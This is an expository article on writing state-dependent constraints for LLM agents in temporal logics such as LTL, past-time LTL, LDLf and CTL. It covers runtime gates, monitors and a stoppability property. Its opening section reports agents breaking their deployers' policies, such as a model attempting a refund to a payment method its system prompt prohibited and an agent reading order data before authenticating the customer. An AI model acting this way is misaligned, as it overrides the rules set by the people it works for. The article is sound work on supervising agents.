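# Expressing state-dependent constraints on agent behaviour in temporal specification languages

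## What is a state-dependent constraint, and what does a temporal specification say?

A temporal specification is a formula that defines which behaviours of a system are acceptable, taking account of the order of events. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted a logic of tense to computer programs. Operating systems were a leading case because they never halt and their users want to be sure that every request eventually gets an answer. In the last few years, researchers have applied the same kind of formula to agents built on large language models (LLMs). In such an agent, an LLM repeatedly chooses a software tool to call and reads the result until the task is done. The tools may open a customer's account or pay out money, and the company that deploys the agent usually has rules about when they may do so.

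Some rules concern a single action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a file-deletion tool, `rm`, whose path must never be "/root". A program can enforce this rule by checking each call on its own.

Other rules make the same call right at one moment and wrong at another. In a travel-booking example from *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), the company manual requires a distance check before any booking, so the agent may not book a flight at step 2 but may book one at step 5. Kamath and colleagues took their cases from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. In one, an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a second LLM that judges outputs against a written policy, used an order number to fetch a customer's order details before establishing who was asking. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to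 send a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card, even though its system prompt prohibited this. Neither call looks wrong on its own. Without any guard, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% on conformance to the benchmark's policies and GPT-5 scored 83.7%. Both reached 100% with Agent-C, a gate that checks each proposed call against a formal specification before the tool runs. A gate that refuses every offending call should produce a perfect score, provided that the formula matches the policy.

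A state-dependent constraint allows or forbids an action depending on something outside the action: what has happened so far, the data involved, or the condition of the system the agent acts on. Six constraints on a shop's customer-service agent illustrate most kinds of state dependence.

- C1: The agent does not access an account unless the user has authenticated and has not logged out since.
- C2: The authenticated user must own the order, and its refund goes to the payment method that paid for it.
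- C3: For every ticket that the agent opens, a closing eventually follows.
- C4: From every situation the system can reach, it remains possible to stop the agent.
- C5: An agent pays a refund only if the latest fraud check known to that agent cleared that same order.
- C6: A sub-agent never holds a permission that its parent lacks.

C1 and C2 simplify two τ-bench policies. (The original refund rule also allows refunds to an existing gift card.) C1 depends only on history. C2 also depends on data, because the logged-in user, the order's owner and the card's holder must match. The shop's database records the ownership whether or not the agent ever looked it up. C3 concerns the future, because opening a ticket creates an obligation to be met later. C4 concerns what could happen, so a run in which nobody pressed the stop button is no evidence that the button worked. C5 starts to matter when several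 agents work at once, because the result of a fraud check that just finished elsewhere may not have reached the agent that is about to pay. C6 compares two agents at every moment after one has started the other.

### From a log to a trace

Turning any of these sentences into a formula requires a mathematical model of a run. A *state* is the values, at one moment, of all the variables a specification can mention, such as who is logged in, which tickets are open, and which card paid for which order. An *event* is one observable step of the agent, such as a tool call with its arguments and result. A *trace* is the sequence of states or events in one run. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, allow a run to be a sequence of either variable assignments or actions. A *prefix* is the part of the trace seen so far. An *atom*, or atomic proposition, is a basic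 statement that is true or false at each position of the trace.

Here is an invented log from the shop with four atoms: *open* (the agent opens a ticket), *login* (a user authenticates), *logout*, and *access* (the agent reads or changes account data).

| Position | Tool call | Result | Atoms true here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open_ticket(topic = "return") | ticket T9 | open |
| 1 | find_user(email = "ana@example.com") | user 17 | login |
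| 2 | get_order(order = "A1") | one camera | access |
| 3 | log_out(user = 17) | done | logout |
| 4 | get_order(order = "A1") | one camera | access |

In the logic, the trace consists of only the last column. The trace violates C1 at position 4, where the agent reads the order again after Ana has logged out.

Getting from the second column to the fourth requires deciding what makes an atom true and what counts as a single position. *Login* should be true only if the lookup found somebody, so the atom has to test the result as well as the call. Kamath and colleagues write this test into their authentication rule, and Anand and colleagues keep separate atoms for a booking attempt and a confirmed booking. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) attaches each tool's reply to the record of the call that prompted it, so that "next" means the agent's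 next action. If replies had their own positions, "next" after a call would usually mean the reply, and the same formula would have a different meaning.

The atoms in the table also leave out the user and the order. This does no harm for C1 in a conversation with a single customer, but C2 cannot be expressed without these details. Agent-C's event record therefore holds the call's arguments, its output and some values read from the shop's database just before the call. One such value is whether a given payment method paid for a given order, which may not appear anywhere in the session's calls and replies.

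A *transition system* describes all the runs that a system could produce, whereas a trace describes only one. The lecture notes *Basics of Model Checking* define a transition system as sets of states, transitions between them, initial states and atoms, plus a labelling that gives the atoms true in each state. A trace is the sequence of labels along a path that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions. For the shop, two yes-or-no variables (whether a user is logged in and whether a ticket is open) give a graph of four states, with transitions for logging in and out and for opening and closing tickets. If the state also includes the most recent call, the labels can also include atoms about events, such as *access*. Several transitions can leave the same state, and where the graph has loops, it represents infinitely many runs.

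Xiao and colleagues also define an agent's execution as a transition system, and a session as one finite path through it. But their states contain the entire event history, a table of remembered facts and a set of counters, and the fields of an event range over unbounded values. The definition is good, but nobody could write out the whole graph, which matters a good deal for checking.

### Linear temporal logic

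Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for constraints on a single trace. Its formulas follow a short grammar, in which p is any atom:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬ and ∧ are "not" and "and", and "or" and "implies" follow from them in the usual way. X is "next" and U is "until". Every formula is true or false at a position i of a trace:

- p is true at i if p is among the atoms true there.
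- X φ is true at i if there is a position i + 1 and φ is true at it.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Three more operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually φ") is true U φ. G φ ("always φ") is ¬F ¬φ. φ W ψ ("weak until") is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, which, unlike U, doesn't require ψ to ever happen. Anand and colleagues use W for their rule that an agent may not book a train or flight until it has checked the distance. If it never checks, it may never book.

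The formula ¬access U login is a first attempt at expressing C1, which forbids account access until a login. It is easiest to evaluate by hand from the last position backwards, because φ U ψ is true at a position exactly when ψ is true there, or φ is true there and φ U ψ is true at the next position.

| Position | login | ¬access | ¬access U login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | **true** |
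| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | false | false |

The formula is false at position 4, where there is an access and no login. Position 3 has neither, so the formula is false there because it is false at position 4. It is also false at position 2, where there is an access and no login. It is true at position 1 because there is a login, and true at position 0 because there is no access and the formula is true at position 1.

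The trace therefore satisfies the formula even though it breaks C1. The formula is satisfied at the first login, and nothing after that login can change its value at position 0. But C1 imposes the condition again after every logout. The fault is the "false" at position 3, where Ana logs out, and a correct formula has to put the condition under a G so that its value at position 3 counts.

LTL is usually interpreted over infinite traces, which suit Pnueli's operating systems because they run forever, but an agent's session ends. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* studies LTLf, the version for finite traces. Both Anand's and Xiao's groups use LTLf for agents, and the clause for X above already follows it, so X φ is false at the last position whatever φ is. The older approach is to make a finished run infinite by repeating its final state.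 For traces of events, adding idle steps is preferable, because repeating the last event would mean that the agent keeps reading Ana's order forever.

### Safety and liveness

C1 and C3 can fail in different ways. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this difference precise. It defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

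P is a *safety* property if every execution outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P. Informally, something bad must not happen, and if it does, it happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. C1 is a safety property. Once the agent has read the order at position 4, no later login can make the run satisfy C1.

P is a *liveness* property if every finite prefix can be extended to an execution in P. Informally, some good thing must happen eventually, and it is never too late for it. C3 is an example. Ticket T9 is still open at position 4, but closing it at position 5, or at position 5,000, would meet C3's requirement for T9.

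Many properties are neither pure safety nor pure liveness properties. The formula ¬access U login fails irreparably if an access occurs before any login, but it also fails if no login ever occurs. It is equivalent to (¬access W login) ∧ F login, where the first conjunct is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their construction, the safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P, and the liveness part contains every execution that is in P or outside the safety part.

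The liveness part is easy to neglect, but an agent that does nothing satisfies C1. Anand and colleagues found unguarded travel agents that never booked anything, and their specification includes a formula with F that requires a successful booking before the session ends.

C4 does not fit this scheme, because two systems can produce exactly the same traces while only one of them keeps a way to stop open in every state. No set of traces therefore captures C4, and expressing it takes a language with quantifiers over possible futures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines "safety property" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, as any temporal-logic formula over an agent's actions and states. C3 is a safety property only in the broader sense, and only Alpern and Schneider's definition has consequences for what a program can detect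 during a run.

### Three ways to check

*Model checking* takes a transition system and a formula and decides whether all the runs of the system satisfy the formula. It can rule out a violation before the agent runs, but it needs a model of the agent. An unguarded LLM agent might emit any call at any moment, so an accurate model contains every order of calls and C1 fails immediately. Model checking becomes worthwhile once the model includes a gate, or tools that refuse improper calls.

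Checking a *finished trace* requires only the formula and one recorded run. Leucker and Schallhart call this offline monitoring. It needs no model of the system, so it works on a black box, but its verdict applies only to the recorded run. If the session in the shop's log ended at position 4, the run violates C1, and it also violates C3 because nobody closed T9. A plan that an agent has written but not yet begun is also a finite sequence, and much the same check applies, except that the results are missing and someone has to guess whether the login will succeed.

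*Monitoring* checks a growing prefix of a run as the run unfolds. At position 4 the monitor can report a violation of C1, and if it sits between the agent and the tools, it can block the call. It can report neither satisfaction nor violation of C3, which is why many monitors have a third verdict, "undecided".

One specification can serve for both live and recorded runs, and Xiao and colleagues tried both. Two of them work at Sponsio Labs, and their system grew out of its software. In live runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which tests agents against operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, their gate raised the rate of correct blocking on forbidden tasks from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. They also replayed recorded runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which grades an agent by the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 got 25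 to 60% of tasks right in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it got none right in all four without breaking a rule. I would not read too much into the zero, because 97 to 99% of the passing runs broke the rule against sending the user text and calling a tool in the same turn, and that alone would bring the figure close to zero.

The same authors prove that the live and offline verdicts agree for safety properties, meaning that a complete run fails exactly when some prefix of it has already failed. For an obligation like C3, the two verdicts can differ, so a live monitor needs an extra check when the session closes.

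### What "more expressive" means

A formula defines the set of behaviours that satisfy it. One language is *more expressive* than another if it can define every set that the other can, and at least one that the other cannot. Two languages are *incomparable* if each can define a set that the other cannot. Adding W to LTL is convenient but does not make it more expressive, because W can already be defined using U and G.

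No list of single-action rules can define C1. Such a list allows some events and forbids the rest, and it accepts a trace when it allows every event in the trace. To define C1, a list would have to accept a login followed by an access, so it would have to allow both events. But then it would also accept an access followed by a login, which C1 forbids. LTL is strictly more expressive than these lists because it can define C1 and can also forbid any single action p with G ¬p.

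The argument has a loophole that engineers use all the time. If each event record includes a flag showing whether a user is currently logged in, then "no access while the flag is off" is a rule on single events, and it enforces C1 exactly. Other software must still track the history to set the flag. Comparisons of expressive power therefore hold only for a fixed set of atoms, and a less expressive language can match a more expressive one if its states carry more information.

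A language with explicit variables for moments of time can express temporal dependencies of any complexity. In 1977, Pnueli sorted specifications by how many such variables they need. A condition that always holds needs one, and a request that is eventually answered needs two. Fairness between two users, where whoever asked first must not see the other served first, apparently needs four. Pnueli deliberately chose a more limited language to find out how much of this expressive power useful properties require.

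## Which constraints can be stated about a single run?

C1, the login rule, turns on the word "since", and past-time LTL has an operator for it. The language adds two operators to LTL, both of which look back:

- Y φ ("previously φ") is true at position i if i > 0 and φ is true at i − 1.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≤ i, and φ is true at every position after j, up to and including i.

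C1 then becomes:

G(access → (¬logout S login))

It is easiest to evaluate the S part from the first position forwards, because φ S ψ is true at a position exactly when ψ is true there, or φ is true there and φ S ψ was true one position earlier. On the shop's log this gives:

| Position | Atom true here | ¬logout S login | access → (¬logout S login) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | false | true |
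| 1 | login | true | true |
| 2 | access | true | true |
| 3 | logout | false | true |
| 4 | access | false | **false** |

The formula fails at position 4, as it should. Its value there doesn't depend on later positions, so it suits a gate that must evaluate the formula before the tool runs.

LTL can also express C1 without past operators:

(¬access W login) ∧ G(logout → (¬access W login))

This formula bans access until a login and reimposes the ban at every logout. At position 0 it has the same value as the past-time formula on every trace. Not counting brackets, it has 12 symbols and the past-time formula has 7. It is also easier to get wrong. If the writer leaves out the part before the ∧, an agent that reads accounts when nobody has ever logged in will pass, because there is no logout to trigger the ban.

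The gap widens when the shop accepts a second form of identification, such as a one-time code that expires. In the past-time formula, (¬logout S login) ∨ (¬expiry S code) replaces the original condition. In the future-only formula, a logout alone can no longer ban access, because the code may still be valid. The natural rewrite needs separate cases for runs where the user logs out before the code expires, runs where the code expires first, and runs where there never was a code or a login. A third form of identification multiplies the cases again.

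### What looking back adds

Past operators do not let LTL define any new sets of runs. Every formula with past operators has a future-only equivalent, meaning one with the same value at position 0, a result that *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) traces to Kamp and Gabbay. Formulas that are equivalent in this sense can still differ at later positions. For example, a U b and F(b ∧ H(a ∨ b)), where H means "at every position so far", agree at position 0 but can differ later in the trace, because H also covers positions before the one where the formula is evaluated, while U does not.

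Laroussinie and colleagues proved that past operators can make formulas exponentially shorter. Their example can be adapted to the shop. Suppose n switches configure the refund system, and one more atom records whether refunds are on. Whenever all the switches are set as they were at the start of the run, the refund status must also match its value at the start. A past-time formula can refer to the start as the position with no predecessor, written ¬Y true, so it needs only one short clause per switch.

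Putting a G in front of any future-only equivalent produces a formula that requires *any* two positions with the same switch settings to have the same refund status, because the part inside the G depends only on the current position and later ones. An automaton that checks this has to store, for each of the 2ⁿ settings, whether refunds were on when that setting last occurred, which takes at least on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states. Since an LTL formula translates into an automaton that is at most exponentially larger, the formula's length must be at least on the order of 2ⁿ, or about a million symbols for twenty switches.

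The same paper studies another operator, N ("from now on"), which discards everything before the current position. In its example, an alarm may ring only if there has been a problem, and problems from before a reset should no longer count. C1 doesn't need N because ¬logout S login already excludes any login before the last logout. But N would be useful for a log that contains many customers one after another, where every rule in a manual of past-time rules has to start afresh with each customer.

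Past operators do not always give shorter formulas. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, compared LTLf with formulas that contain only past operators and are evaluated at the last position of a finite trace. The property "some later position matches the first one on every atom" has a short formula with past operators but needs an exponentially long one in LTLf. Reversing the trace reverses this result, so "some earlier position matches the last one on every atom" has a short formula in LTLf but needs an exponentially long one with only past operators.

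For constraints like C1, however, the past form is a good default. C1 has the shape G α, where α contains only past operators, and Chang, Manna and Pnueli showed that formulas of this shape can express every property in the standard safety fragment of LTL. Artale and colleagues proved that they can be exponentially shorter than equivalent formulas in the fragment, but left open whether the fragment's formulas can ever be exponentially shorter. De Giacomo (2020) points out in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that converting between past and future formulas takes a lot of computation, so anyone who wants the smaller automata that past formulas yield should write the rule in past form from the start.

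### Kamp's theorem

By Pnueli's count of variables for moments of time, C1 needs three:

∀x (access(x) → ∃y (y ≤ x ∧ login(y) ∧ ∀z (y < z ≤ x → ¬logout(z))))

This is a formula of first-order logic whose variables stand for positions. It combines basic statements of the form p(x), x < y and x = y with "and", "or", "not", "for every position" and "for some position". LTL has no variables, so one would expect it to be less expressive.

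Hans Kamp proved in his 1968 thesis that every first-order formula with one free variable, meaning one that is true or false *of a position*, has an equivalent built from until and since. The converse is easy, since until and since are themselves defined by first-order formulas. Kamp's proof took more than 100 pages. *A Proof of Kamp's Theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) gives a much shorter one, which rewrites every first-order formula as a list of alternatives in a normal form. Each alternative describes a chain of positions x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ, with a condition on each position in the chain, a condition on everything in each gap, and conditions on everything before and after the chain. A chain like this translates directly into nested untils to the right of the current position and nested sinces to the left. The difficult step is negation, because "there is no such chain" does not itself have the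 form of a chain. Rabinovich shows that it is still equivalent to a finite list of alternative chains, as long as their conditions may contain until and since.

In 1980, Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed that the until operator is enough to express any first-order formula whose value at a position depends only on that position and later ones. Nothing comes before position 0, so future-only LTL and first-order logic define exactly the same sets of runs. Pnueli's fairness condition, which uses four variables, can therefore be written in LTL.

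The LTL formula may, however, be far longer than the first-order formula. Rabinovich notes that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its length in terms of the first-order formula's. The future-only result also depends on time advancing in discrete steps. If positions are real numbers, no finite set of operators has the same expressive power as the future part of first-order logic.

On finite traces, star-free regular expressions describe the same class. A regular expression describes a set of traces using ";" for sequence, "+" for choice and "*" for any number of repetitions. A *star-free* expression has no "*" but may use "complement", which matches every trace that a given expression does not. De Giacomo and Vardi collect the classical results showing that LTLf, first-order logic and star-free expressions are equally expressive.

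Many stars are harmless. The complement of the empty set is the set of all traces, which gives true\*. "p throughout", or p\*, is the complement of true\*; ¬p; true\*. In the shop's log, where each position has only one atom, C1 is the complement of

(¬login)\*; access; true\* + true\*; logout; (¬login)\*; access; true\*

and every star in it can go in the same way. What complement cannot replace is a star that counts, as in (true; true)\*, which matches exactly the traces of even length.

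### Every even position

Wolper published the best-known example of this limit in 1983: no LTL formula expresses "p holds at every even position". To see how such a constraint could arise, suppose that a planning agent and an executing agent take turns. The planner moves at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may make only read-only calls, whereas the executor may read or write. The log does not record which agent made a call. With p for "read-only call", the obvious formula is

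p ∧ G(p → X X p)

The formula requires p at position 0, and therefore at 2, 4 and every later even position. But the implication also applies at odd positions. If the executor makes a read-only call at position 1, it must also make read-only calls at 3, 5 and every later odd position. The formula therefore rejects a run in which the executor reads at 1 and writes at 3, even though that run is proper.

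No cleverer formula will do. Let wₖ be the infinite trace on which p is false at position k and true everywhere else. The constraint is true of wₖ when k is odd and false when k is even. But a formula containing n occurrences of X has the same value on every wₖ with k > n, so it cannot separate odd from even among them. The proof builds up from shorter formulas to longer ones:

- The atom p is true at position 0 of all these traces, and "not" and "and" preserve agreement.
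- Removing the first position of wₖ leaves wₖ₋₁. So X φ has the value on wₖ that φ has on wₖ₋₁, and φ contains one X fewer.
- For φ U ψ, suppose φ and ψ each have a constant value on all wₖ with k > n. If ψ is true there, so is φ U ψ. If both are false, so is φ U ψ. If φ is true and ψ is false, φ U ψ has the same value on wₖ as on wₖ₋₁, and so on down to wₙ, so all the traces share the value it has on wₙ.

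A finite automaton can check the planner and needs three states to do it. It starts in "planner's turn", where a read-only call leads to "executor's turn" and any other call leads to a failure state that it never leaves. From "executor's turn", every call leads back to "planner's turn".

De Giacomo and Vardi wanted the power of automata in a language that still reads like a logic. Their linear dynamic logic on finite traces, LDLf, puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at a position if some stretch of the trace starting there matches the expression ρ and leads to a position where φ is true. [ρ]φ requires φ at the end of every matching stretch. The planner's constraint becomes

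[(true; true)\*] p

which requires p at every position an even number of steps from the start. LDLf defines exactly the properties that finite automata can check on finite traces, and the standard reasoning problems stay in the same complexity class as for LTLf. Hardware engineers had already felt the need: Intel's ForSpec and the standard language PSL both add regular expressions to LTL.

Company policies seldom depend on whether a step number is even. When one appears to, the specification is usually missing an atom. If the log recorded who made each call, G(planner → p) would express the policy. Otherwise, a hidden variable that flips at every step can serve as a substitute.

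### Sessions that end

LTLf has the same grammar as LTL, and people who learned LTL on infinite traces can easily write formulas that mean something else on finite ones. Take the rule that a frozen account stays frozen:

G(frozen → X frozen)

This is correct on an infinite trace, but no finite trace in which anybody freezes an account can satisfy it. The freeze has to carry over from each position to the next until the last, where X frozen is false.

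The remedy is a second operator, *weak next*, which Artale and colleagues write X̃. X̃ φ is true if φ is true at the next position or if there is no next position. The ordinary X is then called "strong next". On infinite traces the two operators are equivalent, and ¬X φ is equivalent to X ¬φ. On finite traces ¬X φ is instead equivalent to X̃ ¬φ, so moving a negation past X changes it to X̃.

Sometimes strong next is the right choice. "After a refund, the agent's next action is a confirmation" should presumably fail if the session ends straight after the refund. Xiao and colleagues treat such rules this way. Their gate prompts the agent to make the required call next, rejects anything else, and counts the obligation as unmet if the session ends before the call is made.

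The formula for "infinitely often", G F report, also changes meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, it requires the agent to report infinitely many times. On a finite trace, it requires a report at or after every position, including the last, so it means only that the last position has a report, as De Giacomo and Vardi observe. An agent that makes 499 calls without reporting and then reports will pass, while one that reports 499 times and then logs out will fail. F G report, which on an infinite trace means that every step from some point on is a report, also means only that the last position has a report when the trace is finite.

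Nesting F inside G is harmless when an implication separates them. G(open → F close) still requires a closing at or after every opening, and it expresses C3 for a customer with a single ticket. (With two open tickets, one closing satisfies the formula for both, because the atoms do not identify the ticket.)

### Deadlines

A rule that the agent must report regularly needs a limit on the gap between reports. If the limit is a number of steps, LTL is sufficient. "A report now or within the next two steps" is report ∨ X report ∨ X X report. For days or seconds, the trace needs timestamps and the logic needs metric operators, which attach a time interval to the temporal ones. In metric temporal logic, "whenever the system processes a user's data, it notifies the user within 30 days" becomes

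G(process → F₍≤₃₀₎ notify)

where the subscript restricts F to positions at most 30 days later. The deadline also changes what kind of property this is. Without it, the rule is a liveness property like C3. With it, the violation is certain once the log reaches day 31 without a notification, so the rule becomes a safety property, assuming that the timestamps keep advancing.

Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, express the same policy with a past operator, to be checked at each new event:

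¬(¬notify S₍>₃₀₎ process)

Here φ S₍>₃₀₎ ψ means that ψ held at some point more than 30 days ago and φ has held ever since. The formula is false if processing occurred more than 30 days ago and no notification has occurred since. To evaluate it, a monitor has to store only the current time and the time of the earliest processing not yet followed by a notification.

The two versions are not quite equivalent, because the past-time formula has a value only at events. Suppose the system processes data on day 0 and the next event is a notification on day 40. The formula is true at both events, since by day 40 a notification has occurred since the processing, and so the late notification passes. Adding a daily clock event to the log reduces this gap to at most a day, because the formula is false at the clock event on day 31. The clock is worth adding for a customer-service agent, which may be idle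 for weeks between events.

A specification might also require a notification at least every 30 days. Hublet and colleagues write ¬(¬notify S₍>₃₀₎ notify) for "once a notification has been sent, the next must follow within 30 days" and point out that a trace with no notifications satisfies it. Requiring a first notification takes a separate constraint.

### Counting without a limit

No finite automaton can check that, at every point of a run, the agent has made at most as many refunds as there have been purchases. An automaton with n states must end in the same state on two of the n + 1 runs that consist of 0, 1, 2, …, n purchases. Let these two runs have i and j purchases, with i < j. If j refunds are added to each, the run with j purchases satisfies the rule and the run with i purchases violates it. But the automaton goes through the same states on the refunds in both cases, so it gives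 both runs the same verdict, and one of those verdicts is wrong.

LDLf therefore cannot express the rule either, nor can LTL, with or without past operators. A finite automaton can check the rule if the surplus of purchases over refunds has a known limit. If that limit is 1,000, one state for each surplus from 0 to 1,000 and one failure state are enough.

In practice, engineers keep a counter outside the logic. Xiao and colleagues' gate updates its counters at each event and evaluates comparisons such as "the number of calls to this tool is at most 5" before the automaton takes its step. The automaton receives only "true" or "false", so it stays finite. In one of their examples, a contract requires approval before any refund and limits the refund to $42. If the agent obtains approval and then proposes to refund $50, the comparison is false and the contract fails before any money moves. Their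 comparisons are between a quantity computed from the session's state and a constant, so "refunds minus purchases is at most 0" would fit that form. The rule then becomes G applied to a single atom, and its correctness depends on the ordinary code that does the counting.

### The constraints people write

*Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999) provides some evidence of how often real requirements come near these limits. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, tool builders and student projects, for systems ranging from hardware protocols and avionics to user interfaces and databases. About 510 of the specifications (92%) were instances of a small set of patterns.

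The patterns for single events are *absence* (it never happens), *existence* (it happens), *bounded existence* (it happens a given number of times) and *universality* (a condition holds throughout). *Precedence* requires one event to be preceded by another, and *response* requires one event to be followed by another. Both have "chain" versions for sequences of events. Each pattern has a scope, the part of the run where it applies: the whole run, before some event R, after some event Q, between Q and R, or after Q until R. Unlike "between Q and R", "after Q until R" still applies if R never happens.

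For a single ticket, C3 is a response pattern over the whole run. C1 combines two entries: login precedes access over the whole run, and access is absent after logout until login. "Access is absent before login" would be weaker than the precedence, because Dwyer and colleagues treat scopes as optional, so a pattern holds automatically if the event that delimits its scope never occurs. Under the weaker version, an agent that reads accounts when nobody ever logs in would pass.

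The patterns were designed to help with formulas that few people could write or read. One of the paper's examples requires that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. This constraint takes five nested untils in LTL, but can be written in the pattern system as a bounded existence with a "between" scope.

The 92% figure is good evidence that people mostly write simple specifications in LTL and similar languages. It is weaker evidence about what they *need* to specify, because the people who devised the patterns did the sorting by hand, and every specification in the sample had already been written, or at least collected, for a finite-state tool. A rule like C2, which has to match a user, an order and a card, was unlikely to be included. Xiao and colleagues faced a similar limit when they turned the customer-service policies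 of τ²-bench into contracts. Their library has the 37 rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and call order, and it leaves out the rules that depend on facts in the shop's database.

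## When does a constraint need to speak of possible futures?

C4 requires that, from every state the system can reach, it is still possible to stop the agent. A run contains only what happened, so LTL cannot express that a stop was available but not used. Branching-time logics can, because their formulas are evaluated at a state and take into account all the runs that could continue from there.

### The tree of possible runs

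Unrolling a transition system from one of its states gives a tree. That state is the root, the states one step away are its children, and so on. Each path from the root is a possible run. The logics in this section assume that every state has a successor, so every path is infinite and a finished session stays in its last state forever.

CTL\*, which Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, defined in order to compare the two kinds of logic, has state formulas φ and path formulas ψ:

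φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | A ψ | E ψ

ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

- A ψ is true at a state if ψ is true of every path that starts there.
- E ψ is true at a state if ψ is true of at least one path that starts there.
- A state formula is true of a path if it is true at the path's first state. The other clauses for paths are the same as in LTL.

CTL, which Clarke and Emerson introduced in 1981, is the part of CTL\* in which every temporal operator has its own A or E directly in front of it. EF p means that some future reaches a state where p is true, AF p means that every future does, and AG p means that p is true in every reachable state.

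C4 then becomes:

AG EF stop

The atom *stop* is true in states where the agent has stopped. EF *stop* is true in a state if at least one path from it leads to such a state, and AG EF *stop* requires this of every reachable state. An agent that an operator can stop only during its first second would satisfy EF *stop* but not AG EF *stop*.

### Why no LTL formula expresses C4

To compare a formula about runs with a formula about states, Emerson and Halpern adopt the usual convention that a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. In CTL\*, this means putting a single A in front of the formula. Removing runs from a system therefore preserves every LTL formula that the system satisfies.

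However, removing runs can make C4 false. Suppose a system has two states, *working* and *stopped*. A working agent can carry on working or stop, and a stopped agent stays stopped. C4 is true of this system. If we delete the transition from *working* to *stopped*, the only remaining run is one in which the agent works forever, and C4 is false. But that run also belonged to the original system, so any LTL formula true of the original is true of the reduced system. An LTL formula equivalent to C4 would therefore be true of the reduced system, where C4 is false, so no such formula exists. Emerson and Halpern used a system of this shape to prove that EF p has no LTL equivalent, and the same argument applies to AG EF stop.

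The proof relies only on the fact that an LTL formula is true or false of each run separately. The same holds for regular expressions, automata and counters, so none of them helps. Even a language whose formulas describe the whole set of traces would fail, as we can see by restoring the deleted transition and adding a third state, *deaf*, in which the agent is still working but no longer reacts to the stop button. The agent can move from *working* to *deaf* but can never leave *deaf*. If the same atoms are true in *working* and *deaf*, the new system has the same traces as the original, since in both the agent either works for a while and then stops, or works forever. But C4 is now false, because no path leads from *deaf* to *stopped*.

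An engineer who knows about the deaf state can add an atom, *responsive*, for "the process that handles the stop signal is running", and require G responsive. This is an ordinary LTL formula that a program can check at every event. But it replaces C4 only if somebody has established that a responsive agent can be stopped, which is most of what C4 requires.

### The gap in the other direction

Some LTL formulas have no CTL equivalent either. Let p mean that the agent is not writing to the database. The LTL formula F G p then means that the writing ends at some point. The obvious CTL version is AF AG p, but it means something else, as a system with three states shows:

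| State | p | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | true | waiting, writing |
| writing | false | done |
| done | true | done |

The agent either waits forever or waits for a while, writes once and is done. Every run therefore satisfies F G p. AF AG p requires every run to reach a state from which no future contains a write. The run that waits forever never reaches one, because the agent could still write at any moment, so AF AG p is false at *waiting*.

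Emerson and Halpern proved that no CTL formula works, and a recent theorem gives a shorter proof. In *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL*, Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues (2026) show that an LTL formula has an equivalent in CTL with past operators exactly when some deterministic Büchi automaton accepts the traces that satisfy it and no others. Such an automaton reads an infinite trace, has one possible step at each position, and accepts if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

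Suppose that one of these automata accepted exactly the traces that satisfy F G p. If it reads only positions where p is true, it must eventually reach an accepting state, because a trace with p true throughout satisfies the formula. If it then reads one position where p is false, followed again by positions where p is true, it must reach an accepting state again, because the formula only requires p to be true from some point on. Repeating this forever produces a trace that the automaton accepts even though p is false infinitely often, which is a contradiction. So F G p has no equivalent in CTL, with or without past operators.

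### Where the logics overlap, and what lies above them

C1 and C3 belong to both logics. For a single ticket, C3 is AG(open → AF close), and C1 is

A(¬access W login) ∧ AG(logout → A(¬access W login))

Clarke and Draghicescu (1988) showed that a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent only if deleting every A and E from it produces one. Deleting them from C3 gives G(open → F close), which is equivalent to C3. Deleting them from C4 gives G F stop, which is not equivalent to C4, because an agent in the two-state system can work forever without stopping. Deleting them from AF AG p gives F G p, which is not equivalent either. AF AG p has no LTL equivalent, and F G p has no CTL equivalent.

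Translating LTL to CTL is harder. Maidl (2000) gave an exact condition for when an LTL formula has a CTL equivalent that uses only A. The LTL formula must be equivalent to one in a fragment where the current state settles every choice, so "φ or ψ" appears only in the form (p ∧ φ) ∨ (¬p ∧ ψ), and "until" is restricted similarly. As Benerecetti and colleagues recount, Bojańczyk later found an algorithm for checking this condition and showed that it does not cover the whole overlap between LTL and CTL. Some LTL formulas can be expressed in CTL only by using E, even though an LTL formula concerns *all* runs.

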